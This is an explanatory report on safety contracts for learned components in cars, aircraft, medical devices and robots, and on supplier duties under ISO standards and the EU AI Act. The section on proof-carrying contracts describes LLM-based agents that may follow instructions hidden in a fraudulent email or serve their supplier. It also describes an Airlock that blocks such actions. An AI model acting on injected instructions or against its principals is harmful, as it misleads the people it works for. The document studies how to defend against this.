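In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to measure the drawbacks of this protection. They made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. They also tested a new version of the safety layer that is allowed to use the lane markings the learned system detects. This version brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. Each cell of the table covers 10 runs.

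| System | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| New version | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The ten collisions were bound to happen because the replayed commands contained no braking, so the right-hand columns are more informative. The original safety layer stopped the car in nine of ten runs for an obstacle that was not in its path. The new version did so in three, but the journey still took over 40% longer than with the learned system alone.

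The improvement comes from letting the safety layer use information from a network, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues proved that this does not weaken the guarantee if the learned system fails only to detect obstacles and neither obstacle detection nor lane detection uses the other's output. If both fail together, the safety layer may ignore an obstacle straight ahead. In their test, one network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so a common cause could make both fail. They regard correct lane detection as a requirement for safe driving anyway, like working brakes.

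The safety layer also sent the missed obstacle's location to a planning program, which could then choose a new path. In a separate simulator, this allowed the car to finish 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes working sensors and brakes. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, or a following driver who cannot stop when the car brakes hard.

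### Proof-carrying contracts

A Simplex monitor needs a rule, worked out in advance, for when to intervene. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce contracts on software agents without such a rule. These agents are programs, often based on a language model, that use tools to send messages, make payments or book services. An agent may make mistakes, follow instructions hidden in an email, or serve the interests of the company that supplies it. Under the proposed scheme, an agent can use a tool only if it supplies a mathematical proof that doing so will not break the contract.

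Their main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and controls the tools. Each use of a tool has four steps:

1. The Airlock gives the agent the part of the current records that it is allowed to see.
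2. The agent chooses an action, such as booking a hotel for €900, and writes a proof.
3. The Airlock works out what the proof must show. In every situation that fits what the agent can see, the tool's model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the contract.
4. A proof checker examines the proof. The Airlock carries out the action if the proof is correct, and otherwise returns an error message.

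Requiring at least one outcome closes the loophole described earlier, in which an implication is true because its first half is false. Without this requirement, an agent could "prove" an action safe merely because the tool's model does not cover that action.

If the agent has already committed €900, it cannot book a hotel for €1,150, because no correct proof exists for a total of €2,050. If a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the proof for that action fails too. The Airlock does not have to detect the fraud or determine why the agent tried. The trusted program can stay small because it only checks proofs, which is easy, and leaves the agent to find them, which can be hard.

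Whether this protects the family depends on how well the models and records match reality. The paper's main conditions are:

- *Coverage*: the tool's model includes every state of the records that can really arise while the tool runs, including changes that the agent did not cause.
- *Fidelity*: the records remain a true description of the world.
- *Adequacy*: if the records are true and satisfy the contract, the family has the protection it wanted.
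- *Isolation*: the agent can affect the world only through the Airlock.

Suppose the agent books a second hotel for €1,050, bringing the recorded total to €1,950, and the hotel then charges an unannounced €60 fee. Coverage has failed if the recorded total rises to €2,010 although the tool's model ruled that out, and fidelity has failed if the records still show €1,950. The agent's proof was correct in both cases.

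Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the family's protection holds at every moment of the contract. They also assume that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that its own routine starts the contract correctly and keeps it valid between the agent's actions. None of the conditions concerns the agent's abilities or intentions, so the result applies to any agent, including a hostile one. They have published the definitions and proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

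The parties still have to trust the hotel's booking service, the computer that runs the Airlock, and whoever described the tools. The paper recommends listing every such condition and recording how the parties deal with it. They can prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or knowingly accept the risk. A car that used this scheme for braking would have to include the distance to the obstacle in its records. Fidelity would then require that distance to be accurate, which nobody could prove for the camera component.

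It is not yet known how much the proof requirement reduces performance. An agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, even if the action is harmless, and a proof can arrive too late because the Airlock accepts it only for a limited time. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest measuring how often agents find proofs in time and how much useful work they complete, so that a system that refuses everything does not count as a success. Under their theorem, a contract with a deadline is guaranteed not to stay open beyond it, but the trip is not guaranteed to be booked. If the trip in the example is not booked by the deadline, the Airlock starts a refund of the €300 it holds as the agency's payment.

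Enforcement also cannot add a requirement that the parties forgot. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, allows a useless trip. Both parties agreed on the language model that rates the hotels, but a hotel could write its description to get a better score from that model. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company can read whatever the agent sees. The Airlock would enforce a contract just as reliably if two parties used it to make a threat credible or to coordinate against someone else.

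## Reusing a component and replacing it with a new version

An undocumented assumption can be harmless for years and then become dangerous when engineers move a component to another system or replace it with a new version.

### A reused component on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had behaved normally for 36 seconds before both of the inertial reference systems that track its motion and orientation failed together, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

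The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came from Ariane 4. One function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds early in flight than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The programmers had protected conversions of comparable variables in the same part of the code, but not this one, according to the extracts from the inquiry in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*. The error made each unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The second unit gave no protection because it was identical to the first, and the two failed about one data cycle apart. BTW Media adds that Ariane 5 did not need the function after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because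 Ariane 4 had required it.

In contract terms, the software assumed that the value would stay below 32,768. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the crash on the lack of a contract stating this assumption. Critics replied that there was no clear evidence that writing it down would have exposed the fault before the flight. Their objection is reasonable, because the inertial system's specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and tests of the whole control loop simulated the units' outputs instead of running the real units. A written limit would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new trajectory.

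### Evidence that can travel with a component

Graydon and Bate write in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* that producing and checking safety evidence costs far more than writing the software. Reuse therefore brings its full benefit only if engineers can reuse a component's evidence as well as its code. Their example is the fuel gauge of a heavy road vehicle. Manufacturers use the same gauge software with different tanks, fuels and processors. If the gauge reads too high, the driver may run out of fuel and lose engine power, which makes some large vehicles hard to control.

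The middle column of the table follows their analysis, and the right-hand column extends it to a learned detector.

| Can the evidence travel? | Fuel gauge software | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A review showing that the test plan covers the requirements | Records of how people collected and labelled the data |
| Only as a guide | Memory use and execution time on an earlier processor | Error rates with an earlier camera and mix of traffic |
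| No | Test results for newly compiled code, analysis of hazards | Test results on the new car, analysis of hazards |

The test plan and its results are in different rows because compiling the same code for another processor can introduce faults, so developers can keep the plan but must run the tests again. Execution time depends on so many settings that Graydon and Bate would give an earlier figure only to help engineers choose a component. A hazard always belongs to a whole system. The fuel software has no mass or energy, so a wrong output is dangerous only because of the vehicle it runs in.

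A *modular safety case* follows this division. Its main module contains the argument that the vehicle's hazards are under control, which relies on guarantees from the components. Each component has its own module, with the evidence and argument that its guarantees hold. Graydon and Bate propose splitting each component's module into two parts. Assessors would check the first part only once. It would include, for example, the claim that the test plan covers the requirements. The second part would be a template that developers fill in with new test results for each system.

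They also warn against treating a list of assumptions as complete, because developers cannot reliably name everything their software relies on. They cite Ariane 5, where an unrecorded assumption caused an accident. Even when every listed assumption holds, they want engineers to do a new safety analysis for each system, which limits how much work a contract can save.

A contract can also make a component harder to replace by guaranteeing the wrong property. If it guarantees that a reading comes from three redundant sensors, engineers cannot later replace them with a single, highly reliable sensor without revising the safety argument. A guarantee about the reliability of the reading would have allowed the change.

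In *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues call an assumption *strong* if it must hold in every use of the component. A *weak* assumption supports only one additional guarantee. In their example, a strong assumption for an aircraft's wheel brakes is that two pedal signals agree. A weak assumption is that the brakes use a particular processor and compiler, in which case they respond within 10 ms. On another processor the component still works, but engineers have to measure its response time.

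For a camera component, the image format and the camera's position would be strong assumptions, and each kind of weather could have its own weak assumption and error limit. The limit of 32,767 on Ariane 5 would have been a strong assumption, because exceeding it shut down the whole unit. A new version of such a component must refine the strong part of the old contract and still cover every weak guarantee. A detector that drops its guarantee for rain therefore doesn't qualify as a replacement, even if it performs much better in sunshine.

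### When a better component makes the system worse

The refinement rule spares engineers a new test of the whole system only if the other components rely on nothing beyond the old contract.

Suppose the contract for the braking car allows the distance estimate to be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction. In practice, the old camera component's estimates range from 2 m too short to exactly right. The engineers who tune the controller notice this and set it to brake when the estimate falls to 23.5 m. The car needs 23.25 m to react and stop from 15 m/s, and the obstacle is never closer than the estimate, so the car always stops in time.

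The supplier then delivers a version with errors of at most 0.5 m in either direction, four times as accurate as the contract requires. But when this version estimates 23.5 m, the obstacle may now be only 23 m away, in which case the car hits it. Under the contract, the controller should have braked at 25.25 m. It did not because the engineers had relied on a pattern of errors that the contract did not guarantee.

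If the next component is a neural network, training can introduce this mistake without an engineer making it, because a network that learns from another network's outputs adjusts to any errors in those outputs.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an example that Nushi and colleagues found in 2017 in a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists object names and other words that fit the picture, each with a confidence score. A language model writes 500 sentences using these words, and a third component picks the best match for the photograph. One picture showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector also reported a computer that was not there, and the caption put the teddy bear on top of a computer.

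The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and raising the scores of everything actually in the picture to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although the picture contained no person. Kästner and colleagues suggest that raising the score for "glasses" from 0.63 made sentences about glasses more likely, and that the language model rated a person wearing glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear wearing them. They admit that the cause is hard to establish.

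In conventional software, correcting one component can also reveal a fault in another, but a specification then shows which component is wrong. The language model had no specification for what to do with perfect input. The interface between the components was still a list of words and scores, and that format does not record which errors are common or which scores usually accompany them.

### Fixes that fail

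Retraining the next component seems the obvious remedy, but it does not always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that improves one model by its own measure but makes a later model worse, even after developers retrain the later one. Adaptation to old errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They identify several other mechanisms:

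- The new model improves on cases that the next model does not need and gets worse on those it does.
- The next model is too simple to use the better output. For example, it can separate two groups only with a straight line, and the corrected data require a curve.
- The next model has too few training examples to learn the pattern in the new output.
- Two models feed a third, and their errors used to cancel out or their answers used to complement each other. If an update makes the first model agree with the second every time, the third receives less information than before.

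They demonstrated the problem with a system that finds cars and pedestrians in pairs of images from two cameras. Its first model estimates *disparity*, which is how far an object shifts between the two images. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a larger error in distance for distant objects. If the constant is 400, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an estimate of 39 pixels gives a distance of 10.3 m. An object 40 m away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and an estimate of 9 pixels gives a distance of 44.4 m.

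The researchers trained the old version to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 pixels with the old version to 1.21 with the new one. They retrained two kinds of detector on the output of each version and measured the detectors' *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms. The pedestrian tests covered only people within 20 m.

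| Detector | With the old version | With the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on people within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on people within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 |

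Within 20 m, the new version reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to about 1.2 pixels. Beyond 20 m, the error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 pixels. Most cars in the images were fairly far away, so car detection became worse. The differences for cars are small and may be partly due to chance, since Wu and colleagues give only one figure for each combination.

The result for pedestrians is stranger, because the new version was better at the distances tested. Wu and colleagues think that noisier data on distant people made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. When they removed distant people from the training data, the new version gave better results than the old one. For Point-RCNN, however, this only restored the score from before the update.

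Both versions would have satisfied a contract that limited the average disparity error to 1.3 pixels. The new version also satisfies a stricter limit, so the refinement rule would have allowed the replacement. The rule is sound, but the guarantee on average error did not cover what the detectors needed. The new version would have failed a separate limit of 1.15 pixels beyond 20 m. A manufacturer concerned only with pedestrians within 20 m would have had little reason to include that limit.

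Individually harmless updates can also do damage when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that recognises faked medical images and repeatedly revises itself in use. In one run, it accepted seven changes at once after each had passed as safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of genuine images but only 72% of fakes, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. Ten further rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance. Testers therefore need to examine the combination of changes that will go into service.

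Wu and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce such effects. Developers can calibrate a model's outputs so that its scores keep the same meaning from one version to the next. They can also use *positive-congruent training*, which trains a new model to avoid mistakes on cases the old one got right. Neither method guarantees that the next component will work as well as before.

### Version rules for robot modules

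Some harmful updates change what a component declares about itself. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots assembled from separately published modules. In one of its examples, a new version of a grasping module accepts the same inputs as the old one but also needs a graphics processor. After a failed grasp, it tries a different position instead of trying the same one again with more force. A check of data formats would detect neither change.

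Their contracts therefore describe six aspects of a module:

- *Signature*: data types, units and coordinate frames.
- *Behaviour*: what must hold before, during and after a task.
- *Resources*: sensors, motors and computing power, including anything the module must have to itself.
- *Permissions*: for example, how close the robot may come to a person.
- *Recovery*: what the module does after a failure.
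- *Version*: which other modules it needs and what has changed.

The version number follows from these declarations. A *patch* changes none of them. A *minor* release may add abilities but must keep all existing guarantees and must not need more resources. Any change that could break an existing combination requires a *major* release, even if the data format stays the same. Before an upgrade, a program compares the old and new contracts with the robot's equipment and permissions and with the modules that depend on the old version. It then accepts the upgrade, with or without conditions, rejects it or flags it for review.

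Qin and colleagues tested this program on faults that others had documented in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for combining robot software. They finalized the program's rules before writing contracts from the modules' published interfaces.

| Result | First generation, ROS 1 | Second generation, ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented faults | 32 | 16 |
| Predicted from the contracts | 10 (31%) | 10 (62%) |
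| Predicted by the best existing check | 6% | 19% |

The checks for competition over resources and for renamed or removed parts of an interface produced the clearest gains. In a simulation of one predicted fault, two programs sent commands to the same robot's wheels. The robot moved at most 0.08 m in four seconds, compared with at least 0.37 m when only one program controlled it. The checks for permissions and recovery predicted no faults.

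The researchers already knew the faults when they wrote the contracts, which could have influenced the result. They therefore had an automated agent reconstruct the relevant parts of every successful case from public documents. This led them to correct three cases, and the rate for ROS 2 fell from 71% to 62%. The program raised no false alarms on 16 test cases from which they had removed the declared conflict. It wrongly rejected one of six real repaired versions.

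The method does not verify what a module computes. A retrained detector with the same formats, resources and declared conditions would count as a patch, even if it had started failing to detect children. These checks can find incompatible declarations with little effort, but they cannot replace tests of error rates.

### Replaceable policies and learning in operation

Requiring each component to work from every state it may receive is one way to keep it from depending on how the component before it usually behaves. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies this requirement to teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Each contract covers part of a task and sets a time limit, rules for choosing what happens next, and a required probability of success from the worst permitted starting state.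 A new *policy* (a learned rule for choosing actions) can therefore finish in a different permitted state from the policy it replaces without invalidating the next policy's contract.

In the main example, a knight, a king and a rook move through a maze and press plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. Training began with one route, but after about 940,000 training steps the king reached the throne in only 55% of trials from the start of the route's last stage, and almost never pressed the first plate. The program switched to another route and later assigned two of the subtasks to the knight. The six steps of the final plan had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%. Multiplying these rates gives about 96% for the whole plan, and the calculation does not assume that the steps are independent if each rate holds from every permitted starting state.

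That condition is the weak point, because Klukas and Neary estimated the rates from trial runs and say that these are not certified lower bounds for the worst starting state. On three other simulated team tasks, all five training runs reached 100% success in the final evaluation, and the methods used for comparison needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time. All the tasks used small grids. The theory also assumes that idle agents do not disturb active ones, which would be hard to ensure in traffic. Klukas and Neary left refinement between contracts to future work.

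Some components never have a finished version because they keep learning in use. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) considers a drone swarm with three kinds of learning. Each drone adjusts its own network every 20 ms, the swarm updates its coordination every 2 seconds, and a third process revises the learning rules every 20 seconds.

For the third process, Bychkov defines a contract's *margin* as the distance from the current settings to the nearest settings that would break the contract. An update is allowed if its step is smaller than the smallest margin of any contract, because such a step cannot reach settings that break a contract. With the paper's values, one step is at most 0.00001. If the smallest margin were 0.001, the process could make 99 updates, which take 33 minutes, before it had to calculate the margin again.

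The fastest process has a fixed limit on each change. According to the calculations, the information that the drones send to the coordination program drifts by at most 0.05 between the program's updates with this limit, compared with 1.05 without it. The connections that produce safety responses do not learn, so their output stays the same in dangerous situations.

Bychkov calculated these figures without running any experiments. The performance guarantees are loose, since a swarm of 30 drones could lose up to 25% of the best possible score and a swarm of ten up to 47%. Applying the margin to a pedestrian detector would be harder still. Engineers would have to know how far they could change millions of network weights before the miss rate exceeded 7%, and no practical method gives that limit. Freezing the safety-related part of a network is easier to check, but that part then cannot improve.

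### Which tests to repeat after retraining

Suppose a supplier retrains a pedestrian detector for a car's automatic braking system. The contract requires 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is at most 7% in each of three situations. An independent tester runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 encounters, which the developers have not seen.

| Situation | Encounters | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
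|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 320 (4.0%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Rain | 1,500 | 90 (6.0%) | 75 (5.0%) |
| Dusk | 500 | 25 (5.0%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 435 (4.4%) | 320 (3.2%) |

The new version finds more pedestrians overall but exceeds the contract's limit for dusk. The old version met that limit only narrowly, with an upper bound of 6.9%. The manufacturer should reject the update unless it removes dusk from the operational design domain and ensures that the car recognises when dusk begins.

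The supplier adds images taken at dusk to the training data and retrains the detector. The new version misses 20 people in 500 new encounters at dusk, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate, and it also passes in the other two situations. The manufacturer must now decide what else to test.

| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of formats, labels and resources | Yes | A program can do it in moments |
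| False alarms and position errors in each situation | Yes | Fewer misses may come with more of either |
| Calibration and the cut-off for reporting a pedestrian | Yes | Retraining can shift the scores |
| Age of results on the car's own computer | Yes | The new version may need more time |
| Monitors that use the network's internal values | Yes, after adjustment | Retraining changes those values |
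| Joint failures with radar or laser | Yes | The detector may now fail in the same situations as they do |
| Components trained or tuned on the old detector's output | Yes, with the new detector | They may depend on its old errors |
| Proof of a controller that relies only on the contract | No | Its premises have not changed |
| Braking strength | No | It does not depend on the detector |

Regulations may require further tests. The manufacturer also needs to know whether the controller relies only on the contract. It can test this before any update by replacing the detector with a program that produces the worst errors the contract permits. The controller that brakes at an estimate of 23.5 m would fail, because the obstacle is only 21.5 m away when the estimate is 2 m too high. A controller that passes for every permitted error does not need this test again when the detector changes.

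When a learned component uses the detector's output, the detector's permitted errors can combine in far too many ways to test them all. So the manufacturer has to test both components together after each update, with enough encounters at dusk and in rain to check each situation separately.

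## Contracts between suppliers, manufacturers and regulators

After a supplier retrains a component, the manufacturer can repeat the right tests only if the supplier reports the retraining and provides the documents for the new version. A technical contract does not require the supplier to do either, because it describes only the component. The duties of the companies that build and buy the component come from commercial agreements, industry standards and law.

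### Cars

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a manufacturer that orders a component for a particular vehicle makes a *development interface agreement* with the supplier. The agreement names a safety manager at each company, divides the safety activities between them and lists the documents they will exchange. The manufacturer provides the safety requirements, so the supplier has to make few assumptions.

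Many suppliers develop a component before they have a customer for it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a use, a set of vehicle requirements and the interfaces to other parts, and develops the component to fit them. Whoever later builds the component into a vehicle must confirm that these assumptions hold for that vehicle. If an assumption does not hold, the companies have to analyse the effect and change either the vehicle or the component.

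Suppose a supplier develops a camera component for vans and assumes that the camera sits 2.1 m above the road. The component estimates the distance to an obstacle by measuring how far below the horizon the obstacle meets the road. On a flat road, the estimate is the true distance multiplied by the assumed camera height and divided by the real one. A manufacturer then mounts the camera 1.4 m above the road in a car, so every estimate is 50% too long. The controller in the braking example brakes at an estimated 25.25 m, but the obstacle is really 16.8 m away and the car needs 23.25 m to react and stop.

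The supplier could not have found this mistake because it did not know the car. The manufacturer could have found it only if the supplier had written down the camera height. With a learned component, the supplier may not know that the assumption exists. If all the training images happened to come from cameras at one height, the network may depend on that height even though nobody made it a requirement.

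ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers how to derive an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, define the inputs the component must handle, and specify, collect and check data sets. It also covers the safety argument and measures after the vehicle goes on sale. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar et al., 2024) recommends combining ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and with ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but performs too poorly for the situation.

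ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are standards, not laws, so they bind a supplier mainly through its commercial contract. The manufacturer remains responsible to the authorities for the vehicle. Both standards leave the companies to choose numerical limits, such as a detector's permitted miss rate.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) want to connect such agreements more closely to the technical contracts. In *Contract Based Design for Software Defined Vehicles*, Nitsche, Rakow and colleagues (2025) propose linking each contract to its safety evidence and managing both as the software changes. They treat a change to any component as a change to the system, so after an update engineers would check that the new component's assumptions hold in the vehicle, that its guarantees do not break a connected component's assumptions, and that the new combination still refines the vehicle's specification.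 They have used contracts to specify update processes and fail-safe modes, but leave tools and a notation that suits developers to future work.

### Aviation

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement. They cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence of how they specified, trained and tested the network. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency published this issue on 6 March 2024 and planned a third for the period up to 2027.

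The table summarises what an applicant for certification should do under the guidance. The right-hand column applies the guidance to a network that finds the runway in camera images.

| Subject | What the applicant has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the component's requirements from those of the aircraft system and verify the trained model against them | A maximum position error at each stage of the approach |
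| Operating domain | Define the range of each relevant condition, and trace it to the conditions in which the aircraft will operate | Distance, approach angle, brightness and direction of the sun |
| Data | Show that the data are accurate and represent the domain, record their origin, and keep the test data independent | Enough images with low sun, checked by people who did not train the network |

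The guidance also calls for a way to monitor whether inputs stay within the limits for which the applicant has shown adequate performance. Together, these items cover most of the technical fields described earlier.

The concept paper is guidance, not binding law. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general specifications to each area of aviation. No final rule seems to have followed by early December 2026.

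The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for aircraft, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce ARP6983/ED-324, a single standard that each will publish under its own number. Like EASA's guidance, it covers the requirements, operating domain and data of a learned component. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but that June EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's work programme now appears to give a target of December 2026. A supporting report and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

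To certify a learned component today, an aircraft manufacturer has to agree with the certification authority on what evidence is acceptable for each project. The manufacturer's contract with a supplier should allow for requirements that the authority may add later.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in regulating updates. Normally, a manufacturer that changes an approved device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness needs a new review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review. The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

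- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and the way the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

In an example from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, a program in an intensive care unit analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If a new version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer can release it. But the manufacturer needs a new review to claim that the new version also predicts instability 15 minutes in advance, because the plan did not include that use.

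The acceptance criterion in such a plan could require 95% confidence that the new version misses fewer than 10% of emergencies. To pass, the version could then miss at most 38 of 500 independent new cases, by the Clopper-Pearson calculation. The manufacturer sets this limit before it sees the results, so it can't relax it for a version that narrowly fails. But if it tests many versions on the same 500 cases, one may pass by luck, so the plan also has to limit the reuse of test data.

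A change control plan is an agreement between a manufacturer and a regulator, and does not bind the company that supplies the trained network. If the supplier retrains the network for all its customers, the new version may go beyond what one manufacturer's plan allows. That manufacturer then has to keep the old version or apply for a new review, so its purchase contract should guarantee that the old version stays available.

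The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn in use. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as one.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its *provider*, usually the company that sells it under its own name. Paragraph 4 of *Article 25*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

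Suppose a lift manufacturer buys a learned camera component that keeps the doors open while somebody is in the doorway. The manufacturer sells the system under its own name, so it is the provider and has to show that the component is accurate and robust and that its data are suitable. The supplier has much of the evidence. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the agreement is meant to let providers that depend on such suppliers comply with the Act. The agreement does not transfer the provider's duties to the supplier.

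Paragraph 4 exempts third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform many different tasks. Recital 89 only encourages exempt developers to document their work, for example in data sheets. If the lift manufacturer downloads an openly licensed detector, it may be able to inspect the code and weights, but nobody has to answer its questions or report a fault. The manufacturer still has all the duties of a provider and must produce the missing evidence itself.

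The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules by adding AI models to the list of supplies that require an agreement and making breaches of the duty punishable by fines. These fines are in the same category as those for transparency breaches, which are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

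The EU AI Act's duty to make a written agreement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in road traffic management and in water and electricity supply. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act does not apply to cars and aircraft. The laws on cars and civil aviation are in Section B of the Act's Annex I. *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the few articles that apply to products in this section, which do not include Article 25. The EU will instead write requirements into the law for each sector. The July amendment also moved machinery, including industrial robots, into Section B.

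The duty to make agreements, set out in Article 25, may get lost in this transfer. For aviation, EU lawmakers must take into account Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers requirements such as data, accuracy and human oversight, but Article 25 is in Section 3. For machinery, the amendment lists Section 2 and four other articles, but not Article 25. A supplier of a learned component for a lift will therefore have a legal duty to agree on what it discloses, while a supplier of a similar component for a car or robot may have only the duties in its commercial contract.

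The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If a company has sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as substantial modification, but the amendment refers to "significant changes in their designs". It is unclear from the amendment's wording whether retraining a network on new images is such a change. If it is, a manufacturer would have a reason to avoid retraining even when the new version would be safer. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities in the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

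### The Fraunhofer proposal

Article 25 requires an agreement but does not specify its technical contents. Kelly and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, proposed using assumptions and guarantees to derive them. They match each of the Act's requirements to measurable qualities, such as robustness or traceability. For each quality, they write a contract for one company in the supply chain, and every assumption in that contract becomes a requirement on another company.

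Their example is a component that recognises traffic signs. The company that sells it wants to show that people can understand its behaviour.

| What the seller assumes | Requirement that follows | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| People can analyse the component | A description of the network that an expert can follow, and an explanation for each class of sign | Developer of the network |
| Records of its development exist | Records of the training, validation and test data and the training settings | Developer of the network |
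| The component can show what influenced a result | A method that explains individual results | Developer of the network |
| Documents show how the parts of the car interact | Requirements for the component's interface | Company that integrates the parts |

If these assumptions hold, the seller guarantees adequate documents on the component's design, development, licensing and limits of use. *The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heidemann, Herd and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to seven kinds of party, from the company that supplies the data to the person who operates the system. It also links each guarantee to evidence in a diagram like those engineers use for safety cases. Each party's diagram contains only the evidence that party is responsible for.

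The method shows whom to ask for a missing document, but its example contracts are much weaker than the technical contracts described earlier. The traffic sign contract guarantees that documents exist but sets no limit on how often the component misreads a sign. In another example, a robot must stop when a person enters its work area, and the developer guarantees that the person detector is not biased towards any protected group. Nobody can test this guarantee until it sets a maximum miss rate for each group and a confidence level. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that several qualities lack precise measures and that this is a particular problem in contracts between companies.

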